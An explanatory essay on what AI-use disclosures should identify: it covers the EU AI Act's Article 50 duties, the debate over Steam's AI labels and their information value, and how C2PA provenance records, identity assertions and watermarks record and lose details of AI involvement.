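# What an AI disclosure should identify when AI is part of every process

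## What AI disclosures are for and whom they serve

An AI disclosure is a statement that artificial intelligence was used in producing a text, image, decision or action, along with any further details its author chooses or is required to give. Examples include the words "made with AI" under a photograph, an announcement at the start of a phone call that the voice is synthetic, and a block of data inside an image file that ordinary viewers never open. Many organisations disclose voluntarily. In the European Union, much of this disclosure became compulsory on 2 August 2026 under Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

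The official reasons for that duty mostly concern what people believe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud as the risks to reduce. The Commission reasons that people who know where a text or a voice comes from can better decide how far to trust it.

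Disclosure can also serve a different purpose, accountability, which means that people can ask an identifiable party to explain an outcome and can make that party correct it, pay for it or bear a sanction. A disclosure that helps a wary reader may be no help to someone who wants a wrong put right.

Disclosures come in three forms. A visible label is a notice that people see or hear with the content, such as an icon, a line of text or a spoken statement. A provenance record is machine-readable data, attached to the content or kept in a register, about how, when and with what tools the content was made. A retained file stays with the organisation that built or used the AI system, which provides it on request to anyone with a right to see it. The file might hold test results, logs of prompts and outputs, or the name of the person who approved the final text.

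Forms of disclosure that reach more people generally hold less detail. A label reaches everybody but has room for only a few words. A provenance record can hold far more, but a person needs software to read it, and the data has to survive copying and editing. A retained file can include trade secrets and personal data because few people will open it, but everyone else has to trust that it exists.

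### Provider, deployer and principal

Suppose a surveyor at a small firm inspects a house for a buyer and drafts the report with a chatbot that the firm licenses. The company that developed the chatbot and sells it under its own name is the provider. The firm is the deployer because it uses the chatbot under its own authority. The surveyor is neither, since employees who work under a firm's instructions and control do not count as separate deployers, according to the European Commission. A firm that brings in a freelancer to operate the tool on its behalf also remains the deployer. "Authority" means responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how it is used. It does not require technical control, so a firm that does not know how its chatbot works is still the deployer.

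Now suppose the firm lets the chatbot work as an agent, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself, and the agent writes to the seller to ask for the boiler's service history. The agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, is again the firm. But a buyer who uses a personal AI agent to negotiate the price is the agent's principal without being a deployer, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal, non-professional use.

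The surveying firm would become the provider of a new system if it modified an existing generative system with new training data and put it into service under its own name. The buyer takes on no role merely by ordering the report. Similarly, the Commission says that a company that commissions an advertisement but has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer.

### Who needs what

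Suppose next that the report misses damp in a back wall, and that the buyer discovers it after moving in.

Before the sale, the buyer was a reader deciding what to believe. A short, timely indication of how far to rely on the passage about the walls would have helped, especially one that included whether the surveyor had checked it. The seller was a counterparty, someone on the other side of a transaction, and needed to know that a machine had written the email about the boiler, whom it was writing for, and whether that party would stand by anything the machine agreed to.

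Once the damp appears, a warning no longer helps the buyer, who is now an injured person seeking redress. The buyer needs a name and address, and evidence good enough to support a claim. An investigator, perhaps from the firm's insurer, has to reconstruct which system the surveyor used and with what settings, what notes went in, what text came out, and what the surveyor changed. There is too much of this detail, most of it tedious, to print on the cover of the report. A regulator cares more about whether firms across the market are meeting their duties than about this one wall, so it needs records in comparable form and the power to demand them.

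For the buyer, accountability has three steps: identify the party that must answer, obtain an explanation from it, and obtain a remedy or see a sanction imposed. A disclosure can serve one of these and fail another. Consider some that the firm might have made:

- A line on the cover, "prepared with the help of AI", would have put the buyer on guard. It would identify nobody and explain nothing.
- A provenance record naming the chatbot would identify the provider. But the provider's contract is with the firm, and the mistake may have been the surveyor's.
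- A saved log of the session might explain everything. Perhaps the surveyor's notes mentioned the damp and the chatbot dropped the sentence. The log is worthless to the buyer, however, if the firm can refuse to hand it over.
- The firm's signature at the foot of the report would identify a party to pursue. It would leave the cause of the error obscure, and if the firm had neither money nor insurance it would not lead to a remedy either.

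### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 contains four duties. Two fall on providers and two on deployers.

| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Provider | Design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI | The AI is obvious; some law-enforcement systems |
| Article 50(2) | Provider | Mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in machine-readable form, and make them detectable | Assistance with standard editing; no substantial change to the input; some law-enforcement systems |
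| Article 50(3) | Deployer | Inform people exposed to a system that reads emotions or sorts people by biometric traits | Some law-enforcement systems |
| Article 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose deepfakes, and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Some law-enforcement uses; for text, human review plus editorial responsibility |

Under the Act, a deepfake is an image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deepfakes in evidently artistic or satirical works still need a disclosure, but the deployer may place it where it does not spoil the work. A fifth paragraph requires the information to be clear and to be given no later than the first interaction or exposure. A notice inside terms of use that few people read does not qualify.

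In the surveyor's case, the provider has to mark the text that the chatbot generates. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its chatbot Claude. The firm probably doesn't have to give the buyer a label, because a deployer's duty to label text covers only text it publishes. The European Commission excludes private professional correspondence and a consultant's compliance advice to a client from this duty. If the firm had used the chatbot to write an article for its website on flood risk in the town, it would very likely have needed a label, unless someone competent had reviewed the substance and a person or company held editorial responsibility for publishing it.

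So the deployer's duty for text depends on how public the text is, not on how much an error could harm a particular client. That is sensible for a law aimed at mass deception, but it serves the buyer with the damp wall poorly.

The Commission addresses accountability in two places. Providers must design AI agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, and the Commission's reasons include accountability for the consequences of what agents do. Where a publisher relies on the exception for reviewed text, the public should be able to easily find the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. Oddly, this lets readers find out who answers for the text without being told that AI wrote it.

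National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, enforce most of this. The AI Office, part of the Commission, and the European Data Protection Supervisor cover certain systems. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Accountability can end in a sanction such as a fine, but a fine does not compensate anyone for damage.

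### The Code, the Guidelines and the dates

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content sets out how to comply with Article 50's duties on marking and labelling. The Guidelines interpret the whole article, including the parts on chatbots, agents and emotion recognition that the Code does not cover.

Six independent experts led the drafting of the Code, with over 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission published the Code on 10 June 2026. It has one section for providers and one for deployers. Signing is voluntary, and an organisation may sign either section or both. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, on which the member states sit,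 did so on 9 July. This means that signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and supervisors will focus on whether they follow it. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, and authorities can still investigate.

An organisation that does not sign the Code has to show by other means that it complies. The European Commission suggests that such organisations compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, and warns that they may face more requests for information. Signatories need records too. Garina (2026) explains in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the Code commits providers to documented compliance and encourages deployers to keep internal documentation. The European scheme therefore relies a good deal on retained records, as well as on icons and watermarks.

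The European Commission counted about 190 signatories at the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Of those 266, 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section. The provider signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission approved the content of a draft on 20 July 2026, although many summaries treat that as the day the Guidelines became final. Formal adoption was to follow once all the language versions were ready, and the Guidelines would apply only from then. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026),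 last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers the text in 23 of the Union's 24 official languages, all but Romanian. This suggests that formal adoption took place during the autumn, but the only publication date on the page is still 20 July, so the day the Guidelines began to apply remains uncertain. The uncertainty makes little practical difference because the duties come from the Act itself.

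Those duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with one delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of generative systems already on the market before that date until 2 December to add machine-readable marking and make the output detectable. The delay did not apply to the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The delay ended on schedule, as Jarovsky (2026) noted that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

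Nobody has to label old material. The cut-off is based on the date of creation for deepfakes and the date of publication for text on matters of public interest. An article that a chatbot wrote in July and a website posted in September therefore needed a label, unless the exception for reviewed text applied.

All of this settles who must disclose, and when, more firmly than what a disclosure should name. Article 50(4) requires a deployer to disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content, which is little information when AI is involved in nearly everything. A more specific disclosure could identify any of four things. The first is the model, the AI that produced the output, such as the one behind the surveyor's chatbot. The second is the model version, one fixed set of weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), whereas a product name may refer to different weights from month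 to month. The third is the process, which in the surveyor's case means who or what wrote the passage about the back wall and whether anyone competent checked it. The fourth is the responsible party, the person or organisation that answers for the report, regardless of who or what produced it.

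## Whether AI was used at all

The simplest disclosure is a yes or no answer to whether AI had any part in the work. Steam, the largest online store for PC games, has asked developers a version of this question since January 2024. Its owner, Valve, prints much of each answer on the game's page under the heading "AI Generated Content Disclosure". Steam adds more than two thousand games a month and its pages are public, so it is a good place to watch what happens to such a label as AI spreads.

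### The argument from ubiquity

The best-known case against the label comes from Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games. Epic makes the game Fortnite and the Unreal Engine, software on which other studios build their games, and it runs a store that competes with Steam. In a post of 26 November 2025, which TechSpot reproduced, Sweeney wrote that an AI tag "makes no sense for game stores" because nearly all future production will involve AI. Spelled out, the argument runs:

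1. AI will have a part in nearly every game.
2. A label on nearly every game does not help anyone tell games apart.
3. So stores should drop the label.

The step to the conclusion needs a further assumption, that telling games apart is all the label is for.

Sweeney made exceptions for art exhibits, where AI use bears on authorship, and for marketplaces that license digital content, where buyers need to know what rights they are getting. But AI may well become as common among illustrators and sellers of stock images as among game studios. If ubiquity alone made a label pointless, it would be pointless in those places too. So his argument seems to rest on the claim that knowing whether AI was used is useful to gallery visitors and licensees but not to players.

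Many people dispute that. PC Gamer's *Epic boss Tim Sweeney thinks stores like Steam should stop labelling games* argued that the risk of infringing material in AI-made games is enough to justify the label, and that the uproar whenever players discover AI in a game shows how many of them care. Buckley, in *CEO of Epic Games thinks generative AI disclosures „make no sense*, passed on a reader's comparison that every cigarette contains carcinogens, yet the packets still carry warnings. Such a warning helps people decide whether to smoke, even though it doesn't help them choose a brand. The comparison is imperfect because a smoker can quit, whereas if Sweeney is right, a player who objects to AI would have to give up nearly all new games.

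Sweeney's other complaint is that the label does harm. In late 2025, he was mainly worried about small developers, according to GamesRadar+'s *Epic Games boss Tim Sweeney doubles down on his critique*. By the June 2026 interview in PC Gamer's *Tim Sweeney on the future of games* (2026), he was calling the label a "Scarlet Letter" and Valve's policy "really irresponsible". He argued that a new studio has to be on Steam to get noticed, where it can either use AI and face people who want to kill the game, or avoid AI and probably lose to competitors who use it. In October, he went further and accused Valve of making developers write a "political statement" for a "hate mob" to use against them, as Velasco (2026) reported in *Epic CEO Tim Sweeney Attacks Valve's Steam AI Disclosures In Heated Rant*.

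David Goldfarb, founder of the studio The Outsiders, replied that customers have a right to know what they are buying. 薯泥 (2026), in *Epic執行長批Steam強制揭露AI影響開發者生計 Valve多年來阻礙遊戲業發展*, reported that Goldfarb also pointed to Arc Raiders, a hit shooter that players bought despite its AI disclosure, and considered it an open question whether the rule hurts small teams that need AI to survive. Techdirt's *No, Tim Sweeney, Valve Isn’t ‘Irresponsible’ For Having An AI Disclosure Tag* partly agreed with Sweeney that players are wrong to prejudge every game made with any AI, but said that hiding the information would not solve the problem. It also noted that Epic has a stake in the issue, since the next Unreal Engine comes with AI tools built in.

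Sweeney's complaints that the label is pointless and that it hurts sales are hard to reconcile, because the label can reduce a particular game's sales only if players use it to tell games apart. The complaints could both hold if the label is harmful now and will become pointless once nearly all games are made with AI, but that future pointlessness is no reason to drop it now. The case for dropping it now would have to rest on the harm, and on whether buyers who avoid AI are treating developers unfairly or just exercising a preference.

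Valve had not publicly answered Sweeney by 28 October. That month, speaking about the separate issue of cloned and low-quality games, it said it did not want to be "gatekeepers telling developers which tools they should or shouldn't use", as PC Gamer's *Valve admits Steam has an AI slop and cloning problem* reported. Valve still kept the disclosure. On 3 November, it told developers that its reviewers check before release whether a game has properly disclosed its use of AI, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026).

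### How much a yes-or-no label can tell anyone

Information theory can make the premise about labels on everything exact. It measures an answer by how uncertain the answer was beforehand, in bits, where one bit is what you learn from the toss of a fair coin. Suppose that a share p of games carries the label and that the buyer knows p. The average information from checking one game's page is then

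H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p)

Each half of the formula multiplies the probability of one possible answer by its surprise, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability. At p = 20%, finding a label gives 2.32 bits a fifth of the time, and finding none gives 0.32 bits the rest of the time. The average is 0.72 bits.

A Reddit user counted the AI flags on about 63,600 games released since January 2024, and *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'* (McFerran, 2026) reported the monthly shares. The table applies the formula to these shares, alongside some round numbers.

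| Share of games with the label | Where it occurs | Average information per game |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | Steam releases, January 2024 | 0.12 bits |
| 20% | Illustration | 0.72 bits |
| 26.4% | Steam releases, October 2025 | 0.83 bits |
| 49.9% | Steam releases, October 2026 | 1.00 bits |
| 95% | Illustration | 0.29 bits |
| 99% | Illustration | 0.08 bits |

So Sweeney is right that the label would be uninformative if every game carried it, but on Steam it is now at its most informative. It distinguished between new games better in October 2026 than in any earlier month shown, and the share of new games carrying it would have to pass 98% before it became as uninformative as it was at the start. A filter that hid labelled games would have removed half of October's releases. The smaller store itch.io recently added an AI filter. Steam has none, though players have asked for one.

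The formula measures only how evenly a label divides the catalogue. A label for titles in the first half of the alphabet would also score about one bit, though it would be useless to buyers. The formula also assumes that buyers know what share of games carry the label. Someone who believes that one game in five uses AI will get 2.3 bits of surprise from the first label they see, even if 99% of games have one. A universal label can therefore still inform people who don't know that it is universal, and the cigarette comparison is sound in that respect.

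### Marking the exception

When 99% of games carry an AI label, finding the label provides about 0.01 bits of information and finding none provides about 6.6. The average is low only because unlabelled games are so rare. A player who wants games made without AI is looking for those rare ones, so it would make more sense to label them and leave the other 99% unlabelled.

If a human-made mark is valuable, some developers have a reason to claim it falsely. Suppose that out of 1,000 games, 990 used AI and 10 did not. If the developers of 1% of the 990 falsely claim the mark, there are about ten false claims and ten true ones, so a game with the mark is about as likely to have used AI as not. An AI label has less of this problem, because few developers would gain by falsely saying they used AI. A human-made mark therefore needs much stricter checking, and existing schemes vary a lot in how much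 checking they do.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its "Human Authored" certificate for books in January 2025. An author declares that a person wrote the text, signs a licence to use the Guild's trademark and gets an entry in a public database. Authors may use spelling and grammar tools. The Guild does not watch anyone write, so an author can cheat simply by making a false declaration, but the licence gives the Guild grounds to act against a cheat who is caught. The Japanese site that published 松本 (2026), *Steam新作の生成AI使用、26年10月は「約半数」が開示*, announced a looser equivalent for games called Games Without AI, an online showcase of games made by hand, for 25 November 2026.

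Some cameras offer a technical form of disclosure by adding a cryptographic signature to each picture as they take it. California will require new cameras to offer this function from 2028. The signature can show that the file came from a particular camera and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show what was in front of the lens, so someone can still get a signed AI image by photographing one on a good screen. The camera may also have faults. In September 2025 a photographer found that the multiple-exposure mode of Nikon's Z6III could produce a signed file from a picture that the camera had not taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. A signature makes cheating harder than a writer's word does, but it covers only the file's origin and later changes.

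### Disclosed use and actual use

It is hard to tell from the Steam figures whether AI has a part in nearly everything, because they count only what developers disclose. McFerran thinks the true share is almost certainly higher, since the backlash gives developers a reason to keep quiet. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, an independent count, likewise warns that a game without a disclosure may still use AI.

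The label is also less useful than the table implies because some developers don't disclose their use of AI. Suppose that 80 games in 100 used AI and 50 disclosed it. A buyer who sees the label knows the game used AI, but 30 of the 50 unlabelled games used it too. The label therefore removes only 0.24 bits of uncertainty about whether a game used AI, even though it divides the catalogue exactly in half.

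The two counts of Steam roughly agree. For 2026 so far, 41.0% of games have disclosures in GaugeDB's count and 40.1% in the Reddit count. The gap is wider for 2025, at 20.1% and 24.0%, perhaps partly because GaugeDB cannot read the pages of adult-only games. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, the blogger fragwyz took a census of 53,597 games released up to July 2026 and extended the trend to project that the share with disclosures would reach about 50% in 2027 or 2028, but it reached that level in October 2026.

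The share of games that disclose AI depends, though, on which games one counts. 松本 reported from the Reddit count that 47% of 2026 releases with fewer than ten reviews disclosed AI, compared with 14% of those with at least 1,000 reviews. By fragwyz's figures, games without the label also increased, from about 1,030 to 1,320 a month, while labelled games rose from about 13 to 530. So the new labelled games are largely ones that few people play. Most popular games still don't have the label, although this may be because bigger studios, which have more to lose, disclose less.

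Measurements of actual AI use in text and code also depend on what one counts. In 2025 the search-marketing company Ahrefs ran an AI detector over 900,000 web pages it had first found that April. About 74% contained some AI text, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI text. Graphite, another marketing firm, counted an article as AI-generated only if a detector attributed more than half of it to AI. By that measure, about half of new articles were AI-generated from late 2024 onwards. These figures are estimates, because detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text as AI.

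In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions. They estimated that AI wrote roughly 30% of the Python functions that American developers posted to the code-sharing site GitHub at the end of 2024. All these measurements are more than a year old, and the shares have probably risen since, at least for code.

Only 16% of the Steam games that disclosed AI mentioned using it for programming, compared with 63% for art. Yet in the June interview, Sweeney described faster programming as the main thing AI currently offers game studios. The programming figure is most likely low because Valve no longer asks about that use.

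### Where "using AI" begins

A yes-or-no label needs a threshold. On Ahrefs' figures, AI "made" either 74% or 2.5% of new web pages, depending on whether one AI-written sentence is enough to count. A graded scale would lose less information, but somebody must still decide where the lowest grade starts.

In January 2026, Valve changed which uses of AI developers must disclose in its *Content Survey*, the form they complete before release. An earlier version covered any content made with the help of AI tools during development, and named code along with art and sound. Efficiency gains from AI tools are now "not the focus", according to GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*. The revised survey covers content that ships with the game and that players consume, including artwork, sound, narrative and translation, along with the store page. Video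 Games Chronicle's *Epic Games CEO says it’s ‘really irresponsible’ of Steam* took this to mean that developers need not disclose AI coding tools.

This concedes part of Sweeney's point. Valve stopped asking about tools that may soon be in every studio, but it still asks about content, where studios differ. Developers must also describe what they used AI for, and if a game generates content during play, they must tell Valve how they prevent it from producing anything illegal. Only about 3% of the games that disclosed AI generate content during play.

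In practice, the descriptions can contain little detail. Among labelled games, Fragwyz compared 138 successes (at least 1,000 reviews) with 400 flops (fewer than 50 reviews after nine months on sale). The median disclosure was 22 words for the successes and 13 for the flops, and about a third of the flops had a single line of ten words or fewer. The same heading covers a game with one AI-made painting and a game that AI generates as it runs.

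Valve's rewrite of its disclosure rule also seems to have changed who discloses. Using archived store pages, fragwyz found that 22% of the higher-earning labelled games had added the label after release, and that these additions clustered around January 2026. The games had not changed, so the number of labelled games depends partly on how clearly Valve words its rule and how seriously developers take it.

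Even a careful studio can find it hard to tell whether its use of AI counts. The page for a remake of Tomb Raider disclosed that the studio, Crystal Dynamics, had used AI for early exploration and temporary content, and that people had "replaced or refined" any AI-assisted assets. After an outcry, the studio stated that everything in the finished game was "human-crafted". In *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* (2026), Techdirt asked why, in that case, there was a disclosure at all, since Valve's rule covers only what reaches players. The reason may be that some assets were refined rather than replaced. If an artist repaints an AI-generated statue, the statue that ships is partly the AI's work and partly the artist's, so a yes-or-no question about AI use has no good answer.

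Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran into the same difficulty with photographs. In May 2024 it began putting "Made with AI" on images when it detected standard signals of AI use in the file. Some editing programs write such a signal even if the photographer has only used a generative tool to remove a speck of dust, so the label appeared on real photographs. Photographers protested, including Pete Souza, a former White House photographer. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which viewers could click for an explanation. This is harder to call false than "Made with AI", mainly because it gives so little information about how AI was used. In September Meta said it would keep the visible label on AI-generated images but move the notice to a menu for images that AI tools had only edited.

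The European Union's threshold depends on the duty. For the marking that providers must add, the exemption for standard editing presumably covers spellcheckers. According to Reed Smith's summary, the European Commission's final Guidelines also exclude translations, source code, short outputs, output that only other machines receive, and intermediate stages of a production process whose final output is marked. These exclusions don't match Steam's rule very well, because a studio that has AI translate its dialogue must disclose that to players on Steam, while the provider of the translation tool need not mark the text.

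In deciding what must be labelled as a deepfake, the Commission gives more weight to whether the content would mislead than to how much AI was used. AI-generated backgrounds in a film are unlikely to need a label, but an AI-generated actor does. An advertisement may show a real product against an AI-generated background without a label. If AI makes the product look better than it is, however, the picture counts as a deepfake, even if this takes far less AI than generating the background.

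A mistranslated dosage or a faulty line in a payment program can do real damage even if nobody mistook it for human work, and whoever investigates may find no mark showing that AI wrote it. Translation and code could seem safe to leave out because the concern is with deception.

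## What provenance records contain and whether they survive

An investigator can learn from a file's mark only what the software recorded, and only if the mark is still there. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the main standard for such records, which it calls Content Credentials. The EU's Code of Practice does not name this standard, but IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, considers it the only technology that meets the Code's criteria for signed metadata (data stored in a file alongside its content).

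### How a Content Credential works

Suppose the surveyor photographs the back wall for the report, finds a wheelbarrow in the shot, and has an AI editing tool remove it. The tool fills the gap with clean brick and paints over the edge of a damp patch in the process. If the camera and the editing tool both support the standard, each adds a record to the file in the way that C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes:

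1. The software writes assertions, which are separate statements about the file, such as when it came into being and what edits it has had.
2. It computes a hash of the content, a short string of characters that a standard formula derives from the data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash. One assertion must hold this hash, which ties the record to this file and no other.
3. It draws up a claim, which refers to all the assertions and includes a hash of each.
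4. It signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can use a matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this claim.

The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which is usually embedded in the file but can be stored separately. Software that checks the file recomputes the hashes and verifies the signature, so it detects whether someone has altered the picture or an assertion.

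A valid signature does not show that the statements are true. If the editing tool wrongly recorded its work as human, the record would still pass every check.

When the surveyor opens the photograph in the editing tool, the tool starts a new manifest, which refers to the camera's manifest and includes a hash of it. A third program would add a third manifest. An investigator can follow this chain of manifests back to the camera and see that an earlier version existed, but the original picture, with the whole damp patch, may survive only as a thumbnail or not at all.

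The chain can also have gaps. If a picture arrives without a manifest, the next program can only record that the picture's provenance is unknown, or state that AI made it without an earlier record to support this. Software may also shorten a long history to a summary.

### One small manifest, field by field

The C2PA white paper includes an example provenance record for a picture that a fictional company's AI tool made from scratch. Apart from the hash and the signature, the record contains four pieces of information.

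| Field | Value in the example | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Created | How this file began, as opposed to opening an existing one |
| Time | 15 March 2026, 14:30 UTC | When the action took place |
| Software agent | Fabrikam Text2Image, version 3.5 | The tool that performed the action |
| Digital source type | "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" | That an AI model made the whole picture |

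The software agent listed in a record is a product and may not be the model. In another of the white paper's examples, a program called Fabrikam Editor places an AI-generated picture into an existing image, and the record lists the editor but not the model that made the picture. Even when the product and the model share a name, it is unclear how precisely a version number identifies the model.

The digital source type comes from a vocabulary that IPTC maintains, and it records more than whether AI was used. The vocabulary has separate values for a picture that AI made entirely, existing material that AI altered, a composite with at least one AI-generated element, and edits by a person. The surveyor's photograph would count as existing material that AI altered.

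A tool can also record which part of a file it changed. One example in the white paper marks a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels from which AI removed a tree. Another marks paragraphs 3 to 5 of a PDF as the work of an AI writing assistant. For the damp wall, such a rectangle would help the buyer more than the model's name, because it would show which bricks in the picture did not come from the camera. Recording the region is optional, and C2PA accepts that some tools cannot do it.

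The standard can also record what C2PA calls the generation recipe, which may include the prompt, any reference images and numerical settings such as the random seed. An investigator who had all of this and the same model might be able to reproduce the picture.

### The AI disclosure assertion

Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification includes an assertion about the AI model. The white paper says that this assertion provides "full disclosure" of the models used, but its only mandatory field is the model type. The model's name, a unique identifier for it and the level of human oversight are optional, although C2PA asks signers to fill them in where they have the information. The permitted oversight levels are "fully_autonomous", "prompt_guided" and "human_validated", according to the schema that Google (2026) published for its own software. It is unclear whether an outsider could check what these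 levels describe.

The mandatory field identifies very little. The sample values in Google's schema are "c2pa.types.model.onnx" and "c2pa.types.model.flax". ONNX is a file format for storing models, and Flax is a programming library for building them. A sample in the white paper refers to Transformers, a library behind hundreds of thousands of models. In another part of the white paper, the same field contains "diffusion", a technique that many image generators use.

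An investigator who knew only the model type could rule out some suspects. A company whose only model is in a different format, for example, probably did not make the picture. But the investigator could not find the model, obtain it for testing, or work out whom to contact.

Although the assertion was created to disclose the model, it can leave the model out. But software has to attach the assertion to an action or an ingredient, and an AI action should have its own time and software agent. An investigator with the whole manifest would therefore normally have a product name to start from.

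### Who signs the record

The vendor whose hardware or software produced the claim signs it. The surveyor's photograph would have the camera maker's signature on one manifest and the editing company's on the next, and neither signature would identify the surveyor or the firm.

*Identity Assertion* (2024), an extension to the C2PA standard by the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), sets out a way to add them. Under version 1.0, a person or organisation with a digital credential chooses some of the assertions in a manifest and signs a list of them, along with the hash of the file. That signature goes into the manifest as another assertion, and the vendor then signs the whole manifest. Someone checking the file can verify the two signatures independently.

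Several people can sign different parts of the history. In one of CAWG's examples, a photojournalist signs her pictures and her own edits, her photo editor signs the later edits, and a viewer can see both their names and the news organisation's. An organisation can also endorse an individual's assertion by signing over it. The surveying firm could endorse the surveyor's assertion this way, which would give the buyer both names.

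Such a signature generally indicates that the named party authorised the work or took an active part in it. CAWG warns against reading it as proof of ownership, and it does not commit the named party to pay for mistakes. That party may be a device or a program. The signature is optional, but it is the only part of the record designed to identify someone other than the tool's maker.

### What the rules require

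Measure 1.1 of the EU Code commits signatories to record in the metadata whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and to sign and time-stamp that information. Measure 1.2 commits them to keep existing marks when their systems take in marked content, as far as technically feasible. Measure 1.3 only encourages richer records. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) lists five items that Measure 1.3 covers: the AI system, the provider, the time, the identifier and version of the underlying model, and the type of operation, such as removing an object.

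A provider that complies by using C2PA will tend to record more than the Code's minimum. According to the white paper, a manifest for a new AI-generated file must include at least the time and the tool, and the certificate behind a signature normally names the signer.

California requires more by law. The original AI Transparency Act, SB 942, which AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act (2024)* (2024) reproduces, applied to providers with over a million monthly users. It required a hidden disclosure giving the provider, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. Providers also had to offer users a visible label. The law took effect in August 2026, but within weeks the state rewrote it as SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed the user threshold and the visible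 label requirement, kept the hidden fields, and added one for whether the system created or altered the content. The text published by CalMatters (2026) exempts minor changes such as cropping, sharpening and format conversion, and lets the provider give the information through a link to a permanent website.

These marking duties cover images, video and audio. TechInformed pointed out that they leave out text, even though the Act's definition of a generative system includes systems that write text.

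China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025. Article 5 requires service providers to put a hidden label in the file's metadata that gives the content's AI status, the provider's name or code, and a content number. It also encourages watermarks. Article 6 requires platforms that distribute the content to check for this label and add their own name or code, so the record can gain information as the file is shared.

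| Item | EU Code, for signatories | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI generated or altered the content | Required | Required | Required |
| Provider | Encouraged | Required | Required, as name or code |
| System name | Encouraged | Required | Not listed |
| Version | Encouraged, for the underlying model | Required, for the system | Not listed |
| Time of creation or change | Encouraged, though the record itself needs a time stamp where possible | Required | Not listed |
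| Unique identifier | Not listed | Required | Required, as content number |
| Type of operation | Encouraged | Only "created" or "altered" | Not listed |
| Media | Images, video, audio, text | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio, text, virtual scenes |

In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that drafted the Code's marking rules called those rules "aligned" with California's. The general approaches are aligned, but the rules differ considerably for an investigator, because a Californian record must identify the provider, the system and the time, while a minimal European record does not have to.

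None of the three requires the record to name the deployer. If the surveyor's editing tool followed California's rules, the buyer could trace the altered photograph only to the company that made the tool. The unique identifier might lead further if the company can match it to a customer's account, but the Act doesn't specify what the identifier must identify.

### How records get lost

A picture may start in one tool and go through an editor, a content management system, an asset library and an agency before it reaches a website. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) notes that the metadata may be overwritten or become unreadable at any of these hand-offs. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of preserving the record, the chance that it survives all five is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33%. DLA Piper also describes suppliers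 who each assume that another is handling the marking, so nobody does it.

Most of this loss happens without bad intent. Websites shrink pictures to save space, which can remove the record, and older software discards data it doesn't recognise. A screenshot is a new file, so it has none of the original picture's metadata. Anyone can also deliberately remove a record in seconds with ordinary software. Signatories to the EU Code must forbid this in their terms of use, but that will not deter an anonymous fraudster.

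A missing record doesn't show whether AI was used. A photograph without a Content Credential may have come from an old camera, an AI tool that never added one, or a website that removed it.

The Code requires signatories to mark most content with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because its drafters concluded that no single technique was good enough. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to the brightness of pixels, and it can survive a screenshot or a change of format that destroys the metadata.

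### Watermarks and registers

Watermarks hold very little data. Stable Signature, a method that researchers at Meta and Inria published in 2023, hides 48 bits in an image, enough for six characters of ordinary text. The model name in one of the white paper's examples, "Fabrikam AI 2.0", needs 120 bits. AudioSeal, a later Meta method for speech, carries 16 bits.

But 48 bits can distinguish about 281 trillion numbers, so a watermark too small to contain the record can still contain a reference number for a record stored elsewhere. C2PA uses this to recover lost Content Credentials. Software reads the watermark, or computes a fingerprint that stays roughly the same when the picture is resized, and looks up the original manifest in a register. AudioSeal's 16 bits allow only 65,536 numbers, which would be enough to tell model versions apart but not to number every recording.

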